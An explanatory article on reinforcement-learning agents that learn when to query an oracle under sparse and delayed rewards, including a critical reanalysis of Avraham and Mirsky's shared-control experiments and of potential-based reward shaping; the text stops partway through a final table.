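# Learning when to ask an oracle for help: query-or-not policies in reinforcement learning under sparse and delayed rewards

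## The decision to ask or act, and why late rewards make it hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and occasionally it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Many agents can also ask for help when they are stuck. A delivery robot can call an operator, and a small language model can pass a hard problem to a larger, more expensive one. An oracle is any source of help that the agent can query. Despite the name, it can be wrong.

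Each question uses up money, computing time or someone's patience, so the agent must learn when to ask as well as how to act. Its task policy picks its ordinary actions. Its asking policy decides, whenever the choice is available, whether to query the oracle or continue alone. Learning the asking policy would be fairly easy if feedback followed every question immediately. Often the only feedback is success or failure many steps later, which makes it hard to tell which question, if any, affected the outcome.

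### States, actions and Q-values

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its square on a grid, and an action is a move it can make there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the agent's aim as maximising its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward r that arrives k steps from now adds γᵏ × r to the return, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1.

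The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves well from then on. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. The agent starts with a table of guesses, often all zero. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, it corrects one entry:

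Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Suppose the old entry is 0, no reward arrives, the best entry in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new estimate is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the entry moves halfway from 0 to 9, which is 4.5. That 9 comes entirely from the agent's own table, and much of the trouble with late rewards comes from updating estimates with other estimates in this way.

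The Q-value estimates converge to the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never retry one that had looked bad once. The usual remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent chooses at random in a small share ε (epsilon) of cases and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

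### Two places to put the question

The simplest way to let an agent ask for help is to make asking one of its actions, which the learning method can then treat like any other. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), for instance, an agent that labels images of handwritten digits has a help action in addition to the ordinary labels.

The alternative is to treat asking as a separate decision problem with two actions, ask and do not ask. When the agent does not ask, a task policy chooses the move. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, build one of their learners this way, using Q-learning for the decision to ask and a neural network for the task policy. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) describes a similar split for a question-answering program, in which one policy decides whether to ask the teacher a question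 and another gives the final answer.

Splitting the decision keeps the upper problem small, with two values per state however many moves the task has. It also means the agent tries asking more often as it explores. At ε = 0.05, an agent with two options that currently prefers to act alone will still ask by chance about once in 40 visits to a state. If help is one action beside forty ordinary moves, the agent asks by chance only about once in 800 visits. The drawback is that the value of not asking keeps changing, because it is the value of whatever the task policy does next, and that policy is usually still learning. The agent may need help in a state early in training but not later, yet the old Q-values remain until new experience overwrites them.

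### What the oracle returns, and when

The oracle can answer in several ways. It may name an action for the current state, take control of the agent for a while, supply a plan of several steps for the agent to carry out by itself, or reveal the value of a reward that the agent would not otherwise see, as in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A named action changes one step of the episode, while control and plans change many. A revealed reward has no immediate effect and is useful only because it may help the agent choose better later. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) list other kinds of help from human teachers, including goals, example trajectories, evaluations of past behaviour and preferences.

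Lopes and Montesano also point out that the classical theory of learning from queries assumed an unbiased and consistent oracle, while people's ratings and labels are often neither. *Ask to Learn* (2026) allows for a flawed oracle in its problem setup. The learner chooses the situation to ask about, and a collaborator with a fixed and possibly suboptimal policy chooses the action the learner observes there.

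An agent can ask for help during training, during deployment, or both. Help during training can improve later episodes because the agent can keep what it learned, while help during deployment improves only the current episode unless the agent is still learning. If the right sequence of moves never changes, help during training can be enough. But if the right move depends on a hidden coin toss, training can't teach the agent how the next coin will land, so it has to ask during deployment.

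An agent has another reason to ask for help during training, even when a batch of demonstrations seems sufficient. Lopes and Montesano cite a 2010 analysis by Ross and Bagnell in which the error of an agent that imitates good demonstrations grows with the square of the task's length. A small mistake takes the agent into states that the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Asking for help in those states teaches the agent how to recover.

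### When a question pays

Once the agent has a value for each option, the rule is short. Ask in state s if

Q(s, ask) > Q(s, act)

where Q(s, act) is the value of going on alone. If questions have a price, Q(s, ask) is the value after paying it. Avraham and Mirsky use this comparison directly in their Q-learning agent. The rule is only as good as the two numbers in it, and both depend on the discount factor in a way that is easy to miss.

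Suppose an agent is 20 steps from the end of a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Getting help now would raise its probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 0.4 to its expected reward before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away is multiplied by 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the help is worth about 0.14. If asking carries an immediate penalty of 0.2, it is worthwhile without discounting but not with it.

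| Accounting | Act alone | Ask and pay 0.2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | Ask |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 | Act alone |

Asking for the same help, with the same penalty for asking, is worthwhile in one row but not in the other. With γ at 0.95, asking is worthwhile only if the reward is at most 13 steps away. For it to be worthwhile at the full 20 steps, γ would have to be above roughly 0.966.

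Whether the discounted answer is a mistake depends on what the discount represents. If the robot has a 5 percent chance of breaking down at every step, 0.14 is the correct value of the help, and the agent is right not to ask. But designers often choose γ to make learning more stable, while caring only about whether the task succeeds. In that case the agent asks too rarely, especially at the start of an episode, where one mistake can ruin everything after it.

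### Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and credit

The agent in the example knew its chances, but in practice it has to learn them from rewards, which is hard when rewards are sparse or delayed. Sparse rewards are zero or uninformative at most steps, and delayed rewards arrive several steps after the choices that earned them. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the two. When rewards are delayed, the agent's choices may always affect the outcome, with the effects showing up later, whereas when rewards are sparse, hardly any of its actions affect the outcome except in a few rare states or in one particular sequence of moves.

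A test problem in *ReversedQ* (2026), a paper on faster Q-learning, has rewards that are both sparse and delayed. The agent works its way along one of two locks. At each step, exactly one action moves it forward, and any other sends it to a sink for the rest of the episode. There it collects at most one eighth of a point, less than the reward for opening either lock. With four actions and ten steps, for example, random play would open such a lock about once in a million tries.

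An oracle that knew the combination would immediately change those odds, which makes asking very attractive when rewards are sparse. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish exploration, which finds the first success, from credit assignment, which works out which earlier choices produced it. Asking can replace much of the exploration, but it also makes credit assignment harder, because each decision to ask is another choice that may or may not deserve credit. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge, particularly in control tasks that run over many steps.

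Q-learning assigns credit slowly even in the simplest case. An agent walks along a chain of four states, always in the same direction, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last. All values start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The table shows the values after each episode.

| Episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
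| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

Each update uses the estimated value of only the next state. When the agent leaves state 1 in the first episode, the estimate for state 2 is still zero, so the estimate for state 1 doesn't change. The effect of the reward moves back one state per episode, so in a chain of n states it takes n episodes for the estimate for state 1 to change.

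That first update is also tiny. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that a state-action pair i steps before the last receives a first update of only αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. For the first of four states that is 0.5⁴, the 0.0625 in the table. With twenty states and α = 0.1 it is 10⁻²⁰. Later episodes add to it, and an agent that repeats the same route learns sooner than this figure suggests. With n states, the first state's value reaches half its final size after about n/α episodes, here 200. For agents whose routes vary, Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay.

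When the agent asks a question at the start of a long chain of steps, the penalty for asking arrives at once, but the benefit has to propagate back from the end. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and α is again 0.5. After the first episode in which the agent asks, Q(ask) is −0.05 and Q(act) is 0, even if the answer led to success. An epsilon-greedy agent now prefers to act alone and asks only when it explores at random. Without help, it follows the successful route less often, so the value that would raise Q(ask) propagates back even more slowly. *Recursive Backwards Q-Learning in Deterministic Environments* (2024) describes the same pattern without an oracle, on a one-dimensional grid where the final step gives a reward of 10 and every other step gives −1. Values along the best path get worse until the final reward has propagated back to them.

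That paper addresses the problem by updating all the visited states in one backward pass as soon as the agent reaches the end. An older method, the eligibility trace, also passes a reward back over many steps at once, but the signal is multiplied by γλ at each step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and λ at 0.9, about 4 percent of the signal is left after twenty steps. Designers can also add rewards along the way (reward shaping), but these can distort the asking policy.

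Propagating rewards faster does not identify which question deserved the credit. Twenty ask-or-act choices in one episode can form about a million patterns, and a success at the end reinforces whichever pattern the agent used. Most methods treat recency as evidence of cause, as Pignatelli and colleagues note, so a pointless question near the end can receive credit that belongs to a useful one near the start. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. If a question raises the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.55, the agent needs roughly 800 episodes with the question and 800 without it before the difference amounts to two standard errors.

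### Three ways to charge for a question

The most direct way to discourage questions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, the penalty represents the patience of the teacher, who will tire of a program that always asks. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty is a constant c that the agent knows in advance, and an ideal agent asks whenever the expected value of the information is larger than c. Some questions are therefore worthless however little the agent knows. For example, if every policy passes through a certain state and collects its reward, learning the size of that reward changes no decision.

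Penalizing each question requires deciding how many questions a success is worth, and there is often no principled way to do so. Avraham and Mirsky don't set a figure because it depends on the domain, and instead try to keep the number of questions low. An advice budget avoids this decision by letting the agent ask up to B questions without a penalty. But a question used now can't be used later, so the agent should ask only if the answer is worth more now than in the best later use. To judge that, the agent needs the number of remaining questions as part of its state. *Ask to Learn* instead requires the learner to reach a set accuracy with high probability while keeping the number of queries small.

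A designer can also penalize only useless questions, for example those where the task policy would have chosen the oracle's action anyway. But it is hard to define which questions are useless. Agreement between agent and oracle is easy to check, but an agent that was guessing may still have had good reason to ask. When they disagree, the two actions may be equally good, so the question may still have been useless. The designer also cannot observe whether the episode would have succeeded without the answer, because that episode never took place.

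### Separating timing from volume

A learned asking policy may beat an agent that never asks because it asks at the right moments, or only because it gets a lot of help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three baselines: an agent that never asks, one that asks at every step, and one that asks at each step with a fixed probability p. The random baseline can separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of help if the experimenter sets p to the learned policy's asking rate, making it a rate-matched random baseline.

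Suppose an agent succeeds in half its episodes without help and in 90 percent of them with help at every step. A learned policy asks at 30 percent of steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the benefit of random questions grows in proportion to their number, random asking at the same rate succeeds 62 percent of the time. The learned policy's 30-point gain then consists of 12 points from the number of questions and 18 from their timing. Comparing it with a random baseline that asked at 5 percent of steps, and so succeeded only 52 percent of the time, would overstate the benefit of timing. A baseline that asked at 75 percent of steps would match the learned policy's success rate, which would hide that benefit unless the reader also compared how often each policy asked.

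The random baseline must match the policy's query rate over time as well as on average. If a policy asks often in its first hundred episodes and rarely afterwards, the baseline must follow the same schedule, because early help can be more useful to a learner regardless of the state in which it is given.

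## A Q-learning agent that queries an oracle in shared control

Avraham and Mirsky built a Q-learning agent that operates a system jointly with a partner whose inner state it cannot see. At each step, the agent decides whether to ask an oracle what to do. The agent is small enough to follow by hand. In one test problem, its whole asking policy is a table of eight numbers, two for each of four states. They posted a first version of the work in October 2024 and presented it at an IEEE conference in June 2025.

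### A visible control and a hidden partner

In shared control, two agents, often a person and a machine, operate one system together. Avraham and Mirsky give the example of a car that can stop its driver from changing lanes when another vehicle is in the way. The driver chooses to change lanes or stay, the car chooses to allow or restrict, and a fixed rule, the operation protocol, combines the two choices into one outcome. Other protocols might let one side override the other, or blend two steering commands into a weighted sum.

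The learner in this setup is the control (the car, in the example). It knows its own state but not its partner's state or how its partner makes decisions, so the partner is called a black box.

Three of the four test problems replace the car and driver with two automata, small machines with a few states and lettered moves between them. At each step the control picks the letter a, b or c. If the partner has a move with that letter in its current state, both make the move and the step succeeds. Otherwise the step fails, the control stays where it is, and the partner makes a move with a letter of its own choosing. (This rule follows Avraham and Mirsky's formula, which fits their results, but their text requires both sides to pick the same letter.) The main measure is the percentage of steps that fail.

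The task policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier steps forward. In *Synthesizing Control for a System with Black Box Environment*, Iosti, Peled and colleagues (2020) had trained such a network to minimize failed interactions when the controller cannot see its partner's state and has only a limited view of the history. The network gives each letter a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to whether the joint system accepts or rejects the chosen letter.

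### The teacher and the expert

Avraham and Mirsky define an oracle as a function that takes the joint state, including the partner's hidden half, and returns one or more actions. They test two. The teacher knows the whole system and names the control's best action for the long run:

teacher's answer = the control action a that maximises G(s, a)

Here G is the best return that can follow from taking a in state s. The expert knows only the partner's half of the system, and predicts what the partner wants to do next:

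expert's answer = the partner action a that maximises R(s, a)

where R is the partner's immediate reward and s is now the partner's state. Following the expert therefore tends to make the current step succeed. Following the teacher can make it fail on purpose.

The difference matters most in the problem that Avraham and Mirsky call Strategy. At first, the control's only letter is a. After one successful a, it can choose between b and c, and the first one the partner accepts becomes the control's only letter from then on. The partner starts by picking b or c, but the control cannot see which. The partner then makes one move with a, one move with the letter it did *not* pick, and all later moves with the letter it picked.

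The table shows a run in which the partner picks b at the start. If the partner picks c instead, b and c swap places in the table.

| Step | Letters open to the partner | Control follows the teacher | Control follows the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b or c (it takes b) | a, fails | a, fails |
| 2 | a | a, succeeds | a, succeeds |
| 3 | c | b, fails | c, succeeds |
| 4 onwards | b | b, succeeds every time | c, fails every time |

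Step 1 must fail because the control can only play a and the partner can only play b or c. At step 3 the expert correctly reports that the partner is about to play c. If the control also plays c, the step succeeds, but the control is then committed to c just before the partner switches to b for good. The teacher instead recommends b, which fails at that step. The control stays where it is while the partner moves on, and the two agree from step 4 onward.

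In a run of 200 steps, an agent that follows the teacher fails on two steps (1 percent), while one that follows the expert fails on 198 (99 percent). Avraham and Mirsky report the same figures for agents that ask at every step, with no variation between runs.

The agent needs to ask only at step 3, and perhaps step 4, because the control allows only one letter at every other step. An ideal policy would ask the teacher once or twice in 200 steps and would never ask the expert at step 3.

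### Three rules for deciding when to ask

The first of Avraham and Mirsky's three rules uses entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains. For the network's probabilities p(s, a) over the letters in state s it is

H(s) = −Σ p(s, a) log p(s, a)

With natural logarithms, an even choice between two letters has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice of 99 percent against 1 percent has an entropy of about 0.06. The information gain from a question is the entropy now minus the entropy the agent expects to be left with after hearing the answer o:

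IG(s) = H(s) − Σ p(s, o) H(s | o)

The agent queries the oracle if the gain is above 0.25. It can't know the oracle's answer in advance, so it uses the network's own probabilities for p(s, o).

Under the second, simpler rule, which Avraham and Mirsky call the utility rule, the agent queries the oracle when the network gives its preferred letter a probability below 0.95.

These two rules are similar. If the agent always follows the oracle's answer, no uncertainty remains and the information gain is H(s). For a choice between two letters, H(s) is above 0.25 when the preferred letter has a probability below about 0.93 (or 0.96 with base-2 logarithms). Under both rules, the agent then asks when the network is less than roughly 95 percent sure.

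Neither threshold depends on how much trouble a question causes. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) takes this into account in a method for robots that need human help. The robot estimates how much its uncertainty would fall if a person selected between options, took partial control or took full control, and weighs each reduction against the effort the person would have to make.

Both threshold rules also depend on the network's confidence being justified. A network with high confidence in the wrong letter does not query the oracle, so it gets no correction. Avraham and Mirsky recognise this weakness in the information-gain rule, and add that the utility rule can fail when an action's penalty comes only some steps later. Their third rule is meant to account for effects further ahead.

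This is the Q-learning rule, which compares the Q-values of asking and not asking in the control's own visible state. The reward depends on how the step turns out:

- 50 if the step succeeds
- −0.3 if it fails
- a further 50 if the last five steps all succeeded

The fifth success in a row and each later success in the streak earn 100. Avraham and Mirsky added this streak bonus to encourage longer runs of success. They set the learning rate α to 0.5, the discount factor γ to 0.9 and the exploration rate ε to 0.05.

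At step 3 of Strategy, this reward makes the teacher's advice look good in spite of the failure. Without counting the streak bonus, one failure followed by unbroken success is worth

−0.3 + 0.9 × 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 449.7

while one success followed by unbroken failure is worth

50 − 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 47.3

An agent that guesses gets each outcome half the time, averaging about 248. Asking the teacher is worth about 200 points more than guessing, which is worth about 200 more than asking the expert. A rule based only on the current step would compare −0.3 with 50 and prefer the expert.

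The rewards also come quickly. In Strategy, the good or bad consequences of step 3 begin at step 4, and every step returns a success or a failure. Avraham and Mirsky chose the automata to create difficulties with sparse or delayed rewards, but the rewards are briefly misleading rather than sparse in the sense used here, and the delay in Strategy is a single step.

### Results in Strategy

Avraham and Mirsky compare the three rules with agents that never ask, agents that choose letters at random, and agents that ask at every step. They also distinguish between asking only in training and asking in both training and tests. The threshold rules could ask in both. The table gives the failure rates, in percent, with the teacher as oracle.

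| Agent | Cases | Strategy | Combination-lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 47.06 ± 2.19 | 98.3 ± 0.44 |
| Random letters | 50.22 ± 0.46 | 48.29 ± 4.4 | 86.88 ± 2.91 |
| Always asks, training only | 1.04 ± 0.6 | 53.33 ± 4.3 | 0.2 ± 0.44 |
| Always asks, training and tests | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Information-gain rule | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 51.76 ± 3.63 | 39.59 ± 53.77 |
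| Utility rule | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 52.55 ± 5.44 | 0.99 ± 0.7 |
| Q-learning, training only | 1.03 ± 0.61 | 50.2 ± 5.67 | 9.01 ± 6.22 |
| Q-learning, training and tests | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 8.3 ± 17.92 | 2.96 ± 4.55 |

In Strategy, most of the agents fail on about half their steps, as expected from guessing. At step 3 the control has no information about which letter its partner picked at the start, so half its guesses lead to 1 percent failure and the other half to 99 percent. The teacher's help in training doesn't change this, because the partner makes a fresh choice in every run. Even an agent that queried the teacher at every training step failed 53 percent of the time without the teacher.

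The Q-learning agent that could also ask in the tests brought the rate down to 8.3 percent. Avraham and Mirsky attribute the improvement to its asking in the state where one failure has to come first. (They describe the fall as being from 52.55 percent, but in their table that figure belongs to the utility rule. The Q-learning agent that could ask only in training failed 50.2 percent of the time, so the correction makes little difference.)

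The threshold rules could also ask the teacher during the tests, but they did no better than guessing. If the network had given b and c similar probabilities at step 3, both rules would have triggered a question, and the teacher's answer would have cut the failure rate to about 1 percent. Most likely, the network had come to assign a probability above 95 percent to a letter that was right only half the time. The Q-learning agent avoids this problem because it learns its values from the outcomes of asking and not asking, regardless of the network's probabilities.

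Its result varied widely between runs. Avraham and Mirsky mention five tests for each combination of rule and oracle. If the number after ± is the standard deviation across five runs, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is zero to about 31 percent. Even the top of that range is well below 47 percent, which is enough to show that asking in the tests helped, but five runs are too few to tell whether the agent typically gets close to the teacher's 1 percent. The spread is twice the average, which suggests that most runs did very well and at least one did badly.

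The number of runs is also somewhat uncertain. No run of Strategy can fail less than 1 percent of the time, and five numbers that average 8.3 with none below 1 cannot have a standard deviation above about 16, but the table lists 17.92. The same problem appears in Cases, where the Q-learning agent that could ask the expert only in training has a failure rate of 2.64 ± 7.54. Five percentages with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 5.9. Either these entries were calculated from more than five values, or the spread measures something other than variation between runs.

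Even a reliable 8.3 percent would not show that the agent had learned *when* to ask. None of the baselines asks at random moments, so the comparison can't separate timing from volume. In Strategy it is easy to work out what such a baseline would do. Only the question at step 3 matters much, and an agent that asks the teacher at any given step with probability p has that probability of asking there. Its expected failure rate is about

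p × 1 + (1 − p) × 50 = 50 − 49p percent

which comes to 8.3 percent when p is 0.85. An agent that asked at a random 85 percent of steps would do as well as the Q-learning agent. Avraham and Mirsky themselves conclude that Q-learning achieves its low failure rates at the cost of a large and inconsistent number of questions.

The results with the expert are better evidence of learning. An agent that asked the expert at a random 85 percent of steps would fail about 92 percent of the time. The Q-learning agent failed 55.98 percent of the time (± 19.06), close to the 48.83 percent for an agent that never asks. With the same rule and settings, the agent evidently relied on the teacher at step 3 but mostly avoided the expert there. It had learned which oracle was worth asking in that state. This is valuable even if it also asked many needless questions elsewhere.

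### Combination-lock: a sequence the agent can memorise

In Combination-lock, the control chooses a or b three times, and after that it can only choose c. If the three letters were a, b, a, the partner accepts c from then on. Any other sequence sends the partner to a sink, a state it can never leave, where it accepts a and b but not c.

The partner accepts both letters throughout the opening, so all eight possible openings begin with three successes, and a wrong first letter causes no failure until step 4. Over 200 steps, a wrong opening gives 3 successes and 197 failures, a failure rate of 98.5 percent. Choosing letters at random finds the right opening one time in eight, for an expected failure rate of about 86 percent. Avraham and Mirsky measured 86.88 percent.

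Without an oracle, the trained network failed 98.3 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing letters at random. Chance could explain this. A network that settles on one opening gets either everything right or nearly everything wrong for the whole run, and if it picked that opening by chance, it would be wrong in all five runs about half the time. The result suggests that the network learned nothing useful about the first three letters, as one would expect when success follows either choice.

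A teacher almost eliminates the problem. The right sequence never changes, so the network can memorise it during training and then manage without help. Always asking during training, but never afterwards, reduced failures to 0.2 percent. In most training runs with a teacher, the agent soon asked only a few questions per episode.

The expert does not help here, for a different reason than in Strategy. It can identify which letters the partner will accept, but the partner will accept both, and the expert cannot identify which one leads to the sink. Every agent that could ask the expert failed between 86 and 89 percent of the time, about as often as with random letters. The agents also kept asking the expert for longer than they asked the teacher, because the expert's answers gave the network nothing to memorise.

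The information-gain rule, with the teacher, averaged 39.59 percent, but Avraham and Mirsky found that each run ended either near 0 or at 98.5 percent. Two bad runs and three good ones would produce both the average and the spread. In the bad runs, the network presumably assigned high confidence to a wrong letter early on and stopped querying.

They credit the utility rule with solving this problem, since it had no bad runs. They report its failure rate as 0.39 percent (± 0.88) in the text and 0.99 percent (± 0.7) in the table, both low enough to support the claim that the rule worked. But five runs of each rule are too few to show that it worked better than the information-gain rule. The two rules ask under almost the same conditions, and if two bad runs fell at random among the ten, both would belong to the information-gain rule 22 percent of the time. Five runs are also too few to show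 a difference between the utility rule and Q-learning, which failed 2.96 percent of the time (± 4.55) when it could ask in the tests.

### Cases: a ceiling that the results break

The third automaton problem, Cases, should have been hard. The control alternates between a and a choice of b or c, and the right choice depends on a random branch its partner took, which the control cannot see. Avraham and Mirsky write that the control cannot learn this decision, and that it is therefore difficult to reach a success rate above 50 percent.

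The paper's table shows a failure rate of 0.77 percent for the network that never queries the oracle, probably because the partner chooses its hidden branch only once per run and then repeats the same pattern. A network with memory can try one letter, switch to the other if it fails, and be right from then on. If the partner chose a new branch every round, at least a third of the steps would fail, because the control and the partner would fall out of sync each time. Random letters would fail half the time under the repeating pattern, which is close to the measured 50.22 percent.

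The 50 percent figure thus describes a control that cannot use its history, whereas the network can, so we can learn very little about asking from Cases. No oracle can improve much on 0.77 percent, and with the teacher, every trained agent in the table ends up at about 1 percent or below, whether or not it asks.

### Lunar Lander: ten times the questions for the same score

The fourth problem is Lunar Lander, a widely used simulation in which a spacecraft must fire its engines to land gently. Avraham and Mirsky included it as a more realistic environment than the automata. Here they report the game's score (the total reward) as well as the failure rate, which measures only how often the joint operation fails.

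| Agent | Failure rate (%) | Questions in 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 34.3 ± 0.76 | 0 | 212.3 ± 14.9 |
| Random actions | 50.5 ± 1.1 | 0 | −123.6 ± 20.3 |
| Always asks, training only | 21.9 ± 6.9 | 200 | 205.1 ± 6.4 |
| Always asks, training and tests | 0 | 200 | 213.1 ± 5.5 |
| Information-gain rule | 27.5 ± 10.7 | 17.8 ± 10.4 | 206.2 ± 3.4 |
| Utility rule | 23.9 ± 10.9 | 19.7 ± 8.6 | 208.2 ± 6.4 |
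| Q-learning | 28.6 ± 12.0 | 189.7 ± 1.4 | 207.6 ± 2.8 |

All the trained agents land about equally well. The agent that never asks scores 212, slightly more than the agents using any of the three asking rules and about the same as the agent that always asks. The oracle may help with coordination, but it doesn't measurably improve the score.

The failure rates look more favourable. The three rules left them between 24 and 29 percent, which is nearer to the 22 percent of the agent that always asked in training only than to the zero percent of the agent that always asked in both training and tests. Avraham and Mirsky conclude that all three rules were beneficial and, despite this gap, that they came very close to always asking in both.

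With five runs, even the improvement over never asking is uncertain. The Q-learning agent's advantage is 5.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.4. The utility rule's advantage is 10.4 points, about twice its standard error, but with so few runs it would need to be nearly three times the standard error to be clear. Only the two agents that always asked have a clear advantage.

The Q-learning agent clearly asked more questions than the two threshold rules. It asked 189.7 times in 200 steps, or at 95 percent of steps, while the threshold rules asked about 18 and 20 times for much the same reward and failure rate. The Q-learning agent's count was probably recorded during training. An agent that received the oracle's action at 95 percent of its test steps should fail far less than 28.6 percent of the time, since the agent that received it at every step never failed.

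Avraham and Mirsky do not penalize questions in the Q-learning agent's reward, so the agent has reason to ask in any state where an answer makes success even slightly more likely. In Lunar Lander, that appears to have been true of almost every state.

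## What the success-streak bonus and epsilon-greedy training do to the asking policy

The near-constant asking in Lunar Lander probably comes from the reward, the way the agent explored, or both. Avraham and Mirsky do not calculate what their reward and exploration settings imply for the asking policy, so the arithmetic here is not theirs, although it uses only their published figures.

### What one failure costs

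Suppose every step from now on succeeds. If the agent already has at least four successes in a row behind it (a full streak), each new success earns 100, half of it from the streak bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth

100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

An agent that has just failed has to start again. Its next four successes earn 50 each, and the bonus begins with the fifth, four steps later than it would on a full streak. That delay multiplies the value of the bonuses by 0.9⁴, or 0.6561:

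50 / (1 − 0.9) + 0.9⁴ × 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500 + 328.05 = 828.05

If an agent on a full streak fails once and then succeeds ever after, it receives −0.3 now and the fresh start from the next step:

−0.3 + 0.9 × 828.05 = 744.9

The failure therefore reduces the value by 1,000 − 744.9, or about 255. Without the bonus, unbroken success is worth 500, and one failure reduces that to 449.7, a loss of 50.3. The bonus makes the loss from the same failure about five times as large.

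On a shorter streak the agent has less to lose:

| Successes in a row before the step | Value if every step succeeds | Cost of failing once | Part of the cost due to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 828.05 | 83.1 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 864.5 | 119.6 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 905 | 160.1 | 109.8 |
| 3 | 950 | 205.1 | 154.8 |
| 4 or more | 1,000 | 255.1 | 204.8 |

A question that prevents a failure is thus worth three times as much on a full streak as it is just after another failure.

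These values assume that the run never ends. In a 200-step Lunar Lander episode, this assumption makes little difference until near the end, because a reward 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its size. It matters more in the automaton problems, where training episodes grew from one step to 19 and the first ones were too short to earn the bonus.

The bonus can still make good decisions easier to learn. At step 3 of Strategy, it increases the advantage of the teacher's advice over the expert's from about 402 points to about 698 (744.9 versus 47.3).

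### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of going to the goal.

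In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a fixed number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this term to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof is short. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

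Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ receives the same total, so the bonus cannot change how the policies rank. Bahrpeyma adds that the potentials must be bounded in a task that never ends, and that the usual safeguard in a task that ends is to give every final state a potential of zero.

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, also states the theorem's converse. If a bonus does not have this form, then there is some environment and task reward for which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Such a bonus need not do harm in every task, and a designer who knows more about the environment may be able to show that it is safe there.

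The streak bonus depends on the last five steps, so the state has to include a counter before the theorem can apply. Let k be the number of consecutive successes before the current step, capped at 4. Potentials may depend on this counter because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that take the history of visited states as input.

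Now try to find potentials that reproduce the bonus. On a full streak, a success pays an extra 50 and leaves the counter at 4, which gives

50 = 0.9Φ(4) − Φ(4), so Φ(4) = −500

On a shorter streak, a success pays nothing extra and raises the counter by one:

0 = 0.9Φ(k + 1) − Φ(k)

Working backwards, Φ(3) = −450, Φ(2) = −405, Φ(1) = −364.5 and Φ(0) = −328.05. These values match the bonus on every success, but not on failures. A failure on a full streak resets the counter to zero, for which a potential-based term would pay

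0.9 × (−328.05) − (−500) = 204.8

The actual bonus is zero on a failure, so it equals a potential-based term plus a penalty of about 204.8 for breaking a full streak. The last column of the table also lists the penalties for breaking shorter streaks.

No other choice of potentials would remove the mismatch. Starting from a full streak, the bonus adds 500 to the return of an agent that always succeeds and nothing to the return of one that always fails. A potential-based term would add the same amount to both.

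The fine can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent is on a full streak and its teacher recommends failing now. If the agent ignores the advice, it will succeed five more times and then fail twice in a row. Everything else succeeds in either case.

| Reward | Fail once now | Fail twice, starting five steps later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the streak bonus | 449.7 | 443.6 | Follow the teacher |
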